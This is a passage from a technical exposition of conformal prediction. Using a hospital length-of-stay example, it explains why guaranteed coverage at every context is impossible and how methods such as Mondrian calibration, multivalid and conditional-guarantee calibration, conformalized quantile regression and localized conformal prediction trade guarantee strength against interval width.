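Coverage at every context may be more than the hospital needs. Barber and colleagues studied the weaker requirement that, for every distribution, coverage be at least 1 − α within every group of contexts that contains at least a share δ of patients. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the intervals must be right at least 90 percent of the time in any group that makes up 5 percent of patients or more. Any collection of contexts that large counts as a group, even if nobody has named it or it has no medical meaning. At δ = 1 the requirement is marginal coverage, and if it holds for every positive δ, it is per-context coverage.

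A simple way to meet the requirement is to ask for marginal coverage of 1 − αδ. The earlier bound on a group's miss rate then becomes αδ/p, which is at most α for any group with share p ≥ δ. The 99 percent intervals that protected the frail tenth of patients are an example.

For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the required marginal coverage is 1 − 0.005, or 99.5 percent. Without policy weights, a finite interval needs at least 199 calibration episodes, because ⌈0.995(n + 1)⌉ exceeds n for any smaller n. With exactly 199, the threshold is the largest score, so a single episode determines the width of every interval.

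The table shows the effect of other choices of δ at α = 0.1. The last two columns assume a large calibration set and a model that predicts every patient's mean correctly. The second-to-last column also assumes that errors are normally distributed with the same standard deviation (SD) for every patient. The last column uses the earlier population of 90 percent steady and 10 percent frail patients.

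| Smallest protected share δ | Marginal coverage needed | Fewest episodes for a finite interval | Half-width, equal variance (SDs) | Half-width, steady and frail patients (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 9 | 1.64 | 2.32 |
| 50% | 95% | 19 | 1.96 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 98% | 49 | 2.33 | 12.8 |
| 10% | 99% | 99 | 2.58 | 16.4 |
| 5% | 99.5% | 199 | 2.81 | 19.6 |
| 1% | 99.9% | 999 | 3.29 | 25.8 |

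Protecting groups of 5 percent makes the intervals about 70 percent wider if errors are equally variable for everyone, and more than eight times as wide in the mixed population. A steady patient with a predicted stay of 14 days would get an interval that runs up to 33.6 days, above the safety limit of 30, although this patient has practically no chance of staying that long.

A change of policy further increases the number of calibration episodes needed. With 1,000 calibration episodes, a return has an infinite threshold if its weight exceeds about 111 at the 90 percent level, or about 5 at the 99.5 percent level. The kidney patients' long stays from the earlier example have a weight of 40, so they would need roughly 8,000 calibration episodes to get a finite threshold at the 99.5 percent level.

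Errors in the weights also matter more for small groups. With the stricter level, the miss rate of a group with share δ is at most α + Δ_w/δ. If α is 10 percent, a Δ_w of 0.02 raises this limit from 10 percent to 50 percent for a group with a 5 percent share.

### Why nothing does essentially better

The simple remedy widens the intervals for everyone, without trying to identify which patients are hard to predict. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can gain a real advantage by widening them only where necessary while keeping the guarantee for all groups and all distributions.

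Their bound compares every such method with someone who knows the true distribution. Let L(1 − t) be the shortest average length that this person could achieve with marginal coverage of 1 − t. If a method satisfies the group requirement and contexts have no atoms, its expected length is at least the smallest value, over all c between 0 and 1, of

(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ).

Each value of c gives a simple randomized method that builds intervals with marginal coverage 1 − cαδ, reports them with probability (1 − α)/(1 − cα), and otherwise reports the empty set. Before the randomization, the miss rate in any group of share δ or more is at most cα, so the coverage afterwards is at least (1 − cα) × (1 − α)/(1 − cα) = 1 − α. Setting c = 1 gives the simple remedy, and c = 0 gives the coin toss. No method with this guarantee can have a shorter expected length than the best of these methods would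 have if the distribution were known perfectly. With a good enough model, and under some conditions on the distribution, split conformal prediction comes close to that length.

When errors follow the same normal distribution for every patient, intervals with a total length of 3.29 standard deviations give each patient exactly 90 percent coverage. But a method that guarantees coverage for all groups in all distributions must produce longer intervals on average, even in this population. At α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound on their average length is smallest at c = 1, where it is 5.61 standard deviations.

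No method can guarantee coverage at every start state because a group of contexts can be practically indistinguishable from a group of outcomes. Suppose we list a billion episodes drawn from the original world, and in a second world every patient is a random draw from that list. If the hospital has 1,000 records and one new patient, the chance that any episode on the list appears more than once among these 1,001 is about 0.0005. Apart from such repeats, the data have the same distribution in both worlds.

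Because no single context has positive probability, no two episodes on the list share a context. We can therefore pick out the 5 percent of episodes with the most unusual returns for their contexts and treat those contexts as a group. In the second world, this group has a 5 percent share, and every patient in it has an unusual return. The guarantee applies to all groups of this size, so the method's intervals must contain at least 90 percent of these returns. The data look almost the same in the original world, so the intervals must do so there as well.

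In general, a method that meets the group requirement must also have coverage of 1 − α within any set of context-return pairs that has probability at least δ. To see where 1 − αδ comes from, take a prediction set that doesn't depend on the records, and let t be its overall miss rate. If t is at least δ, the misses themselves are a set of pairs with zero coverage, which breaks the requirement. If t is smaller, add other pairs to the misses until the total probability is δ. The miss rate within this enlarged set is t/δ, which can be at most α, so t is at most αδ. (Sets that do depend on the records, or on a coin toss, can use the randomization described above, which is why c appears in the bound.)

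Another option is to allow exceptions, for instance by requiring 90 percent per-context coverage for all but 5 percent of patients. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat this as essentially the same requirement with different values of α and δ. On the list of a billion episodes, each context has only one return, so a fixed prediction set meets the 90 percent requirement in a context only if it covers that return. At most 5 percent of the contexts may be exceptions, so overall coverage must still be at least 95 percent. Useful guarantees become possible if the analyst restricts which groups count, for example to a short list fixed in advance.

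### What escapes the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply if the same start states occur repeatedly. If six yes-or-no facts describe each patient, there are 64 possible contexts. If these are equally common, 1,000 calibration episodes give about 16 per context, which is enough to calibrate each one separately.

Twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million contexts. Each is an atom, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply, but in practice the problem is the same. Suppose all the contexts are equally common, and alter the world so that everyone with context x stays 170 days. With 1,000 records, the chance that any of them has context x is below 0.001. By the earlier argument, a method with distribution-free per-context coverage must include 170 days at x with probability at least 0.899 in the original world. John Duchi and colleagues extended the impossibility result, in 2024 work on data from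 multiple environments, to distributions in which every context has a very small probability. This case is important because real measurements always have finite precision. A hospital that records kidney function to two decimal places has only atoms, but most are too rare to be useful.

Some contexts can also be common while others are unique. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that if atoms (contexts with positive probability) don't account for all the probability and returns are unbounded, the prediction set for a new patient still has a positive chance of being infinitely long. Frequent start states can get useful intervals of their own, but this doesn't help patients whose contexts never recur.

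Coverage at every context is possible under assumptions about how returns depend on the context. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of ordinary linear regression. If returns are normally distributed with the same variance everywhere, and their mean is a linear function of the context, the standard prediction interval has exactly 1 − α coverage at every context, even in small samples. Records from other patients can be used to estimate the line and the variance, which determine the distribution of returns at x. The altered worlds in the proofs break these assumptions, so the method doesn't have to allow for them. If the assumptions are false, the guarantee no longer holds. The variance differs between steady and frail patients, for example, so this interval would again miss too many of the frail patients' stays.

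A weaker assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar patients have similar distributions of returns. Records from patients near x then provide information about x. But even if patients' responses to each dose vary smoothly, a policy can introduce jumps. A rule that gives the low dose below some kidney reading and the high dose above it can produce very different returns on the two sides of the cutoff. The analyst knows the target policy and so knows where these jumps could be, but a method that averages over nearby patients on both sides of a cutoff would blur them.

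Barber and colleagues describe work showing that, under smoothness assumptions, coverage at each context approaches 90 percent as the number of records grows. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because those results hold for a fixed data distribution as records accumulate, while the impossibility proof starts with a fixed number of records and then uses a distribution under which they are uninformative about x. However many episodes the hospital has, it can't conclude that it has enough without some assumption about its patients.

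The theorem also applies only to guarantees, so a method can still have good per-context coverage in a particular hospital. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* describes a line of research whose methods improve per-context coverage in experiments but guarantee only marginal coverage.

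## Can coverage be guaranteed for named groups?

If the hospital names a few groups before it calibrates, it can guarantee 90 percent coverage within each one, without assuming anything about how returns depend on contexts. The impossibility results don't rule this out, because they rely on contexts that hardly ever recur, and the hospital sees frail patients constantly, even if no two have exactly the same context.

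### Calibrating each group separately

The simplest method works when every patient belongs to exactly one group. The hospital splits the calibration set by group, sorts the scores within each group and computes a separate threshold for each. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced this in 2003 as *Mondrian conformal prediction*, named after Piet Mondrian's paintings of rectangles. *With Malice Toward None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to demographic groups and calls the goal *equalized coverage*.

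The proof applies the earlier rank argument to one group. Suppose the policy does not change, the new patient is frail, and the calibration set includes 19 frail patients. All 20 episodes are independent draws from the distribution of frail patients' episodes, so their scores are exchangeable. The interval built from the 18th smallest frail calibration score therefore contains the new patient's return with probability 90 percent. The earlier bounds on marginal coverage hold within each group, with n replaced by the group's number of calibration episodes. A finite 90 percent interval therefore requires at least nine calibration episodes in every group.

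In the example with steady and frail patients, separate calibration gives half-widths of about 1.64 days for steady patients and 16.4 for frail ones. A frail patient with a predicted stay of 25 days gets an interval of 8.6 to 41.4 days, compared with 22.7 to 27.3 under pooled calibration. The new interval extends well past the 30-day safety limit, which is appropriate because the patient has a 31 percent chance of exceeding it.

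Separate calibration can also compensate for a poor model, though the width of the interval depends on the choice of score. Suppose the model predicts 4 days too few for the kidney patients whose stays have a standard deviation of 1 day. If the score is the absolute error, their interval extends 5.3 days on either side of the prediction, and its lower half is nearly useless. Romano and colleagues also describe a version that calibrates the two ends separately, with a 5 percent miss rate for each. For these patients it gives an interval from 2.4 to 5.6 days above the prediction, which is as short as a perfect model would allow. This version needs at least 19 episodes per group, because each end uses a 95 percent quantile.

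Romano and colleagues tested separate calibration on a 2016 US survey, predicting how much medical care each of 15,656 people had used. The groups were 9,640 non-white and 6,016 white respondents. They averaged the results over 40 random splits. Each split used a fifth of the data for testing and divided the rest equally between fitting and calibration. The target coverage was 90 percent, and the interval lengths are on a logarithmic scale.

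| Method | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Length, non-white | Length, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled calibration | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Separate calibration, shared model | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
| Separate calibration, one model per group | 90.3% | 90.1% | 2.76 | 3.18 |

Only the calibration has to be done separately for each group. A shared model can learn from everyone's records, and here it gave slightly shorter intervals than separate models did. A better score, based on estimated quantiles, also helped. With it, even pooled calibration covered 90.5 percent of non-white and 89.4 percent of white respondents, although pooled calibration doesn't guarantee coverage for either group. Each group had more than 2,000 calibration points, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with small groups.

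### Adding the policy weights

For a new policy, Taufiq and colleagues propose in an appendix that their weighted method be run on each group separately. For a frail patient, the analyst computes the masses as before but uses only episodes from frail patients.

The original proof still applies because these masses depend only on the ratios between weights. Restricting both policies' distributions to frail patients multiplies the correct weights by a constant, which cancels in the ratios. With exact weights, coverage in each group is therefore at least 1 − α under the target policy.

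The cancellation also protects the intervals from errors that scale all of a group's weights by the same factor. If every estimated weight for kidney patients is twice what it should be, their separately calibrated intervals don't change, whereas a pooled calibration would give their episodes too much influence. The analyst still has to estimate correctly how the weights vary between returns within the group.

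Taufiq and colleagues state the loss from estimated weights, Δ_w, only for marginal coverage, but their argument also works within a group. If we rescale the true and estimated weights so that each set averages 1 over the group's old episodes, and define Δ_g as half the average absolute difference between them, then coverage in the group is at least 1 − α − Δ_g, under the same condition on heavy tails.

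In the earlier example where all the weight error fell on a tenth of patients, Δ_w was 0.02, but Δ_g for this group is 0.2, so separate calibration guarantees the group only 70 percent coverage. Actual coverage may be better. Suppose the model predicts the same stay for everyone in the group, and the hospital calibrates an upper bound on length of stay that the longest tenth of old stays exceeds. The new policy makes those stays 1.4 times as common, so the miss rate is 14 percent and coverage is 86 percent.

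### Groups defined by what happens

All the groups so far depend on the context, so the hospital knows a patient's group before the first dose. Taufiq and colleagues allow a group to be any set of context-return pairs with positive probability under the target policy. For example, the hospital could put stays of up to 30 days in one group and longer stays, which are violations, in another.

Nobody knows in advance which of these groups a new patient will belong to, so the analyst compares each candidate return with the threshold for the group it would fall into. For example, a candidate of 20 days is compared with the threshold from the shorter stays, and a candidate of 45 days is compared with the threshold from the longer ones. The prediction set contains all candidates that pass, and it can have a gap.

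Among patients who will exceed the limit, at least 90 percent then have a set that contains their actual stay. Marginal coverage doesn't guarantee this, and in the earlier example the pooled intervals missed every serious bleed. But the outcome guarantee is an average over all patients who exceed the limit, so it doesn't ensure 90 percent coverage for any particular kind of patient. It also doesn't identify who is at risk. If the model predicts an ordinary stay for everyone, every patient's set will include a range of very long stays, even for the 90 percent who never bleed.

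*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) combines the two kinds of group by requiring equal coverage between demographic groups among people with the same outcome. It finds that this requirement generally conflicts with equalized coverage. A group's overall coverage is the average of its coverage at each outcome, weighted by how common that outcome is in the group. For example, frail and steady patients may have the same coverage at every length of stay, with lower coverage for long stays. If long stays are more common among frail patients, then frail patients have lower coverage overall.

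### How small can a group be?

Suppose the calibration set has 2,000 episodes and 100 of them, or 5 percent, come from kidney patients, far more than the minimum of nine. If the policy weights reduce the effective sample size to a tenth of the actual number, the whole set is equivalent to 200 equally weighted episodes, but the kidney group is equivalent to only 10.

A reduction to a tenth is realistic. In the example where doctors chose the high dose half the time and the new rule chooses it 80 percent of the time, the average squared ratio of dose probabilities is 0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36 per decision. Over six decisions this becomes 1.36⁶, or about 6.3, so 100 episodes are worth roughly 16. If the new rule chose the high dose 90 percent of the time, they would be worth about 5. (These figures use the raw products of ratios. Policy weights average the products over episodes with the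 same context and return, which can make the effective sample size somewhat larger.)

With ten equally weighted episodes, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. The probability that it covers less than 80 percent of future kidney patients is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The table below repeats this calculation for other groups, treating the effective episodes as if they were ordinary, equally weighted ones.

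| Group's share of 2,000 episodes | Episodes in group | Effective episodes | Average coverage | Chance that true coverage is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 100 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 400 | 40 | 90.2% | 3% |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 90.5% | 7% |
| 5% | 100 | 10 | 90.9% | 11% |
| 2% | 40 | 4 | 100% (infinite interval) | 0% |

The effective sample size is only a rough guide, because individual weights determine whether a threshold is finite. The kidney group's 100 weights sum to about 100, so a candidate return has an infinite threshold if its weight exceeds about 11. If very long stays occur only after six high doses, their weight is 1.6⁶, or about 17, and the group's intervals include all of them. Pooled calibration with 2,000 episodes would give a finite threshold for any weight up to about 222. Separate calibration therefore reveals the lack of evidence, but the resulting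 interval is useless for planning.

Zhang and colleagues' method, which keeps only the episodes whose doses match an artificial draw, needs even more data. At the 50 and 80 percent dose probabilities, it keeps 1 in 64 episodes, so the kidney group would retain one or two of its 100. To keep nine on average, the group would need 576 episodes, and the hospital about 11,500 in total.

### When groups overlap

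A patient can be over 80 and frail and have failing kidneys. To calibrate separately, the hospital would have to treat every combination as its own group. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, which leaves an average of about two of the 2,000 episodes for each. Barber and colleagues suggested calibrating each overlapping group on its own and giving a patient the largest threshold among their groups. This guarantees at least 90 percent coverage in every group, but many patients get wider intervals than they need.

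Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, fit all the thresholds together. Their first algorithm, BatchGCP, starts from any initial threshold and adds one adjustment for each group the patient belongs to. A frail kidney patient gets the initial threshold plus the frail adjustment plus the kidney adjustment. The algorithm chooses the adjustments that minimize the *pinball loss*, which for a score s and a threshold t is

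0.9 × (s − t) if s is above t, and 0.1 × (t − s) otherwise.

Raising the kidney adjustment by a tiny amount e lowers the loss by 0.9e for each kidney patient whose score is above their threshold and raises it by 0.1e for every other kidney patient. At the minimum these two effects balance, so nine times as many kidney patients are at or below their thresholds as above them, which is 90 percent coverage. Every group has its own adjustment, so the same balance holds in all groups at once, even when they overlap.

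This calculation applies to the calibration patients, and coverage for new patients is only approximately 90 percent. Jung and colleagues prove bounds on the error that hold with high probability over the calibration set, assuming that scores don't concentrate too heavily in any narrow range. The bound for BatchGCP shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of calibration episodes, so halving it takes about 16 times as much data.

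A group with 90 percent coverage overall could still have, say, 100 percent coverage for members with high thresholds and 80 percent for those with low ones. The second algorithm, BatchMVP, aims for 90 percent in each combination of group and threshold, which is called *multivalid* coverage. It repeatedly finds the combination with the largest squared coverage error, weighted by how common the combination is, and shifts the threshold for its members. It stops when all groups are within a set tolerance, but because of the weighting, rare combinations may still have large errors.

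In a simulation by Jung and colleagues, the variance of the outcome depended on ten yes-or-no features. Each feature defined two groups, one with the feature and one without, so there were 20 groups and every point belonged to ten of them. They used 5,000 points to fit the model, 15,000 for calibration and 20,000 for testing, and ran the experiment 50 times with a coverage target of 90 percent. BatchGCP's coverage was almost exactly on target in every group, and BatchMVP's was off by at most about one percentage point. A single threshold gave too little coverage in the noisiest groups, while the largest-threshold rule gave too much in nearly all groups. These conditions were favourable, with about 7,500 calibration points per group and no policy weights.

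### One condition for groups and changes in the patient mix

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, replace the list of groups with a class F of functions of the context. Write 1{Y ∈ C(X)} for a variable that is 1 if the interval contains the return and 0 if it misses. Their goal is

E[f(X)(1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every f in F.

If f is 1 for everyone, the condition requires marginal coverage of exactly 1 − α. If f is 1 for kidney patients and 0 for others, the left side is the group's share times the difference between its coverage and 1 − α, so the group's coverage must equal 1 − α. If F contained every function, the condition would require per-context coverage, which cannot be achieved. The analyst therefore picks a smaller class, such as all weighted sums of a few group indicators or patient features.

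The method, *augmented quantile regression*, resembles BatchGCP but includes the new patient in the fit:

1. Take a candidate return y for the new patient and compute its score.
2. Add the new patient, with that score, to the n calibration episodes.
3. Among the functions in F, find the threshold function g with the smallest total pinball loss over all n + 1 patients.
4. Keep y in the prediction set if its score is at most g(x).

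The analyst doesn't have to repeat this for every candidate. All candidates below a cutoff score pass and all above it fail, so the analyst only needs to search for the cutoff.

The proof extends the balancing argument. At the minimum, moving g slightly in the direction of any f in F cannot reduce the loss. If no score lies exactly on its threshold, this means that

f(Xᵢ) × (1 if patient i's score is at most g(Xᵢ), otherwise 0, minus (1 − α))

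sums to zero over the n + 1 patients. Now let the candidate be the new patient's actual return. All n + 1 patients are then exchangeable and the fit treats them alike, so each term has the same expected value. The terms sum to zero, so that value is zero, including for the new patient. This is the required condition.

In practice the fitted function does pass exactly through some scores, typically about as many as it has adjustable coefficients. The method counts these as covered, so coverage in each group is at least 1 − α but can be higher. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the excess is at most

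(number of groups) / [(n + 1) × (the group's share)].

With 2,000 episodes and five groups, coverage for a group containing 5 percent of the episodes can exceed the target by up to 5 percentage points. With 20 groups the bound on the excess is 20 points, which places no upper limit on coverage. A randomized version of the method removes the excess. The lower bound on coverage holds for any sample size and any distribution, unlike the guarantee for BatchGCP. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, leaving the new patient out of the fit gave noticeably low coverage once there were 5 to 10 adjustable coefficients per 100 calibration points. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes a variant of BatchGCP that subtracts the fitted threshold from each score and then applies the usual single-threshold rule to the differences.

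The condition also maintains coverage when the mix of patients changes. Suppose the share of frail patients rises from 10 to 30 percent. Frail patients become three times as common and steady ones 7/9 as common, so let f be 3 for the frail and 7/9 for the steady. Weighting the old population by f gives the new one, and the condition for this f makes coverage in the new population 1 − α. For any other mix, f is another weighted sum of the same two group indicators, so one calibration works for every mix. The context weights of Tibshirani and colleagues need a separate calibration for each mix, and in this example they left frail patients with 67 percent coverage. The guarantee doesn't extend to changes within a group, such as other hospitals referring only their frailest patients, unless F contains a function that describes the change.

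Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on predicting violent crime rates in US communities. They fit the model on 650 communities, calibrated on 650 and tested on 694, and repeated this for 200 random splits. Their function class included the percentages of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents. Coverage met the 90 percent target overall and when they weighted communities in proportion to each percentage, whereas split conformal prediction met it only overall. They gave age and income weaker protection by adding a more flexible set of functions with a complexity penalty. The intervals covered too few of the older communities and too many of the high-income ones.

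Gibbs and colleagues' argument extends to changes of policy if the policy weights are exact, though they don't consider this case. The analyst multiplies each patient's pinball loss by w(Xᵢ,Yᵢ), and the new patient's by w(x,y). At the minimum, the weighted terms sum to zero. Given the n + 1 pairs, the new patient is pair i with probability proportional to that pair's weight, so the expected value of the new patient's term is again zero. Because the new patient's weight changes with the candidate return, searching for a single cutoff may no longer work, and the analyst would then have to check a grid of candidate returns. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no published method that does this for off-policy returns. The only result it found on groups was *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), which recommends running Taufiq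 and colleagues' method separately on each subgroup.

### Groups that nobody named

Coverage for a named group is still an average over its members, so the bound on miss rates from the marginal case also applies within the group. If a subgroup makes up a tenth of the frail patients, its intervals can all miss the true value while frail patients as a whole have 90 percent coverage.

Calibrating separately for each group may not help if the groups are the wrong ones. Suppose the hospital calibrates separately for patients under and over 80, and a tenth of each age group is frail. Both age groups then have the same mix of scores as the whole population, so both get the old half-width of 2.32 days. Coverage is 90 percent in each age group but still 18 percent for frail patients of any age.

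Sometimes the hospital has to make predictions for a group it has not seen, such as a clinic that has just opened. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, treat the clinics themselves as exchangeable. They compute the 90 percent quantile of the scores at each calibration clinic, then take a high quantile of these values as the threshold for the new clinic. If this second quantile is also the 90 percent quantile, with the usual correction, the intervals cover at least 90 percent of the new clinic's patients with probability at least 90 percent. The interval is finite only if there are at least nine calibration clinics, however many patients each has. The method also assumes that the new clinic is a typical draw from the same population of clinics, which would be doubtful for one that specializes in the frailest patients.

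### Choosing groups after seeing the scores

The guarantee requires the analyst to fix the groups without looking at the calibration scores. Suppose there are 20 equally predictable groups with 19 calibration episodes each, and the hospital introduces the new rule only in the group with the narrowest interval. That group's calibration scores happened to be the smallest, and the true coverage of its interval has a median of about 75 percent.

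An analyst can safely search for groups in the first part of the records, which the calibration doesn't use. Gibbs and colleagues did something similar with microscope images of cells from 14 experiments. New images came without a record of their experiment, so they used separate data to train a model that estimates the probability that an image came from each experiment, and built F from those probabilities. Coverage was close to the target across experiments and cell types. They also suggest that an analyst who sees poor coverage somewhere can probably make small adjustments to F and recalibrate, but this is a practical judgement that their theorems don't support.

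### The price in width

Adding more groups or features tends to make the intervals wider. Gibbs and colleagues simulated outcomes unrelated to any of the features and found that the average interval still got wider as they added features. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that its method produced sets significantly larger than optimal in experiments, and attributes this partly to the stronger guarantee.

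In small groups, the width also varies widely between calibration sets. If a group of frail patients has nine equally weighted episodes, the half-width is the largest of the nine errors. If those errors have a standard deviation of 10 days, the half-width falls between about 12 and 25 days in four out of five calibration sets. Exactly 90 percent coverage requires a half-width of 16.4 days.

Romano and colleagues argue that differences in interval width between groups are useful because they show where the model's predictions are less certain, which could prompt someone to collect more data or measure better features. For example, new measurements could shorten the frail patients' intervals if they explained some of the variation in how long those patients stay.

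## Can coverage be brought closer to a single start state?

When the hospital calibrates by named groups, a patient's coverage is guaranteed only on average over each group they belong to. To get closer to the individual, the hospital can use a score that adjusts for how unpredictable each patient is, or calibrate mainly on patients who resemble the new one. It can also make assumptions about its data under which per-context coverage approaches 90 percent as records accumulate. The impossibility theorem still applies, so each approach gives either a weaker guarantee or one that depends on assumptions.

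### Scores that adapt to the patient

The simplest adaptive score divides the error by σ̂(x), an estimate of how widely returns spread at that context:

|y − f̂(x)| / σ̂(x).

The analyst can get σ̂ by fitting a second model to the size of the first model's errors on records outside the calibration set. The interval then runs from f̂(x) − q̂σ̂(x) to f̂(x) + q̂σ̂(x).

If the hospital in the earlier example, with 90 percent steady and 10 percent frail patients, knows that the standard deviations are 1 day for steady patients and 10 days for frail ones, then every patient's score is the absolute value of a standard normal variable. The threshold is 1.64, which gives half-widths of 1.64 days for steady patients and 16.4 days for frail ones, with 90 percent coverage for both types. Separate calibration gives the same result, but this method uses the whole calibration set for everyone.

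If σ̂ is twice as large as it should be for every patient, q̂ halves and the intervals don't change. Errors in σ̂ matter when they differ between patients. The table varies σ̂ for the frail patients and keeps it correct for the steady ones, again with a large calibration set.

| Estimated SD for frail patients (true value 10) | Half-width, steady (days) | Half-width, frail (days) | Coverage, steady | Coverage, frail |
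|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 98% | 18% |
| 5 | 1.81 | 9.0 | 93% | 63% |
| 10 | 1.64 | 16.4 | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 1.59 | 31.9 | 89% | 99.9% |

Marginal coverage is 90 percent in every row, so it gives no hint of which row the hospital is in.

Yaniv Romano, Evan Patterson and Emmanuel Candès introduced *conformalized quantile regression* in 2019. The analyst first estimates a low and a high quantile of the return at each context, usually the 5 and 95 percent quantiles. The score is

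max{q̂_low(x) − y, y − q̂_high(x)},

which is positive when the return falls outside the estimated range and negative when it falls inside. Calibration then moves both ends outwards by the 90 percent quantile of these scores, or inwards if that quantile is negative.

This works better than scaling when returns are skewed. For patients with an even chance of a serious bleed, the true 95 percent quantile lies among the bleeds. An interval that ends there contains nine in ten bleeds, but the pooled intervals in the earlier example contained none. However, the training data must include enough bleeds to estimate that quantile.

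The correction adds the same number of days to everyone's range, so it can do little about a large local error. Suppose the estimated range is right for steady patients, but for frail patients it extends only 8.2 days on either side of the mean, half as far as it should. Calibration adds about 0.19 days to each end, which leaves frail patients with 60 percent coverage.

With either score, per-context coverage depends on the quality of the estimates. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* bounds the gap between a context's coverage and its target by the sum of three errors, under regularity conditions and with no change of policy:

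- the error in estimating the score;
- the noise from having a finite calibration set;
- a mismatch that would remain even with a perfectly estimated score and unlimited calibration data.

The mismatch is why frail patients have 18 percent coverage when every patient gets the same interval width. Conformalized quantile regression has zero mismatch, and its total error is of order δ + 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where δ depends on how well the model has learned the quantiles. More calibration episodes reduce only the 1/√n term.

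In the earlier simulation from *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, a fifth of the contexts were noisy, with a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1. Even with a perfect estimate of the mean, constant-width intervals would miss about 72 percent of outcomes in those contexts. When the simulation used quantiles from a random forest trained on 500 points, split conformal prediction had low miss rates in all contexts, including the noisy ones. This result comes from one distribution with a single feature, which is an easy case for quantile estimation.

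### Calibrating on similar patients

*Localized conformal prediction*, which Leying Guan proposed in a 2023 paper, keeps the same score but changes the threshold by giving more weight to calibration patients whose contexts are close to the new patient's. A function called a *kernel*, written H(x, x′), determines the weight from the distance between two contexts. A box kernel gives equal weight to every context within a distance h, called the *bandwidth*, and none to the rest. A Gaussian kernel makes the weight proportional to exp(−distance²/2h²), so it falls smoothly with distance.

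In the basic version, calibration episode i gets the mass

H(Xᵢ, x) / [H(X₁, x) + … + H(Xₙ, x) + H(x, x)],

and the remaining mass goes to infinity. The threshold for the new patient is the 90 percent quantile of this distribution.

The basic version can fail to provide even marginal coverage. Suppose half of the hospital's patients share a common profile, and the other half are split equally among ten rare types, each with a different complication. With a suitable box kernel, every rare type is close to the common profile but not to the other rare types. Suppose also that rare patients always have larger scores than common ones.

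A rare patient's neighbourhood then contains their own type, which is 5 percent of all patients, and the common profile, which is 50 percent. Their own type makes up one eleventh of the neighbourhood, which is less than 10 percent, so the threshold comes from the common patients' scores and every rare patient's interval misses. Common patients' neighbourhoods include everyone, so their thresholds are high and their intervals never miss. Overall coverage is therefore 50 percent. More and smaller rare types could lower it further, and Guan proved that the basic version's marginal coverage can be arbitrarily low or arbitrarily high.

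Guan's full method fixes this by replacing each score with a local rank, the kernel-weighted share of nearby patients whose scores are no larger. It then applies the ordinary conformal rule to the ranks, including the new patient in the calculation. A rare patient's rank is always above 0.9 and a common patient's is at most about 0.5, so the 90 percent threshold falls among the rare patients' ranks. Overall coverage returns to 90 percent, and coverage for rare patients is 80 percent.

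Guan proved only marginal coverage without assumptions. A per-context result also holds under smoothness conditions, and local coverage improves in experiments. In *Conformal prediction with local weights*, Hore and Barber (2023) designed a variant with a local guarantee that holds for every distribution.

### A random prototype

Their method, *randomly localized conformal prediction*, requires the kernel to be a probability density in its second argument, so that H(x, ·) describes how to draw a random context near x. It has three steps:

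1. Draw a context x̃, the *prototype*, from H(x, ·), where x is the new patient's context.
2. Give calibration episode i a mass proportional to H(Xᵢ, x̃), and place a mass proportional to H(x, x̃) at infinity.
3. Use the 90 percent quantile of this distribution as the threshold for the new patient's score.

This version differs from the basic one only in centring the weights on the prototype, x̃. H(Xᵢ, x̃) is how likely patient i would have been to produce the same prototype. Once we know x̃, contexts that often produce it become more likely for the new patient, in proportion to H(·, x̃). The context weights of Tibshirani and colleagues correct exactly for this known change in the mix of contexts. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α given the prototype, and averaging over prototypes gives the same bound for marginal coverage.

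In the example with ten rare types, suppose the prototype is chosen with equal probability from the profiles near the patient. A common patient has eleven possible prototypes and a rare patient has two. When the prototype is the common profile, rare patients account for about 85 percent of the weight and their coverage is 88 percent. When the prototype is a rare type, patients of that type account for 35 percent of the weight and their coverage is 72 percent. Coverage for rare patients again averages 80 percent, and overall coverage is 90 percent.

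Hore and Barber also prove a bound for any set B of contexts. Let X be a random patient's context and X̃ its prototype. Coverage among patients in B is at least 1 − α minus

[P(distance from X to X̃ exceeds ε) + P(X is in B and within 2ε of its edge)] / P(X is in B),

for whichever ε makes this smallest. With a box kernel we can set ε = h, and the first term vanishes. The loss is then at most the share of the group within 2h of its edge. Two patients who could produce the same prototype are at most 2h apart, so only patients near the edge can have thresholds that depend on people outside the group.

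For example, suppose age is the only feature and patients between 60 and 70 are evenly spread. If the kernel reaches six months in each direction, a fifth of these patients are within a year of 60 or 70, and the guaranteed coverage is 70 percent. Reducing the reach to six weeks raises the guarantee to about 85 percent. The hospital doesn't have to choose the age range in advance, because the same intervals satisfy the bound for every range at once. A similar bound applies if the mix of patients changes gradually with age.

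This still isn't coverage at a single age. The interval also depends on a random draw, so two runs on the same patient and the same records can give different intervals, which may be hard to explain to a doctor.

### Bandwidth, width and the number of features

A smaller bandwidth h makes the guarantee more local but leaves fewer episodes to calibrate on. The effective number is roughly proportional to n·hᵈ, where d is the number of features. With a box kernel, the interval is infinite if fewer than nine calibration patients lie within h of the prototype.

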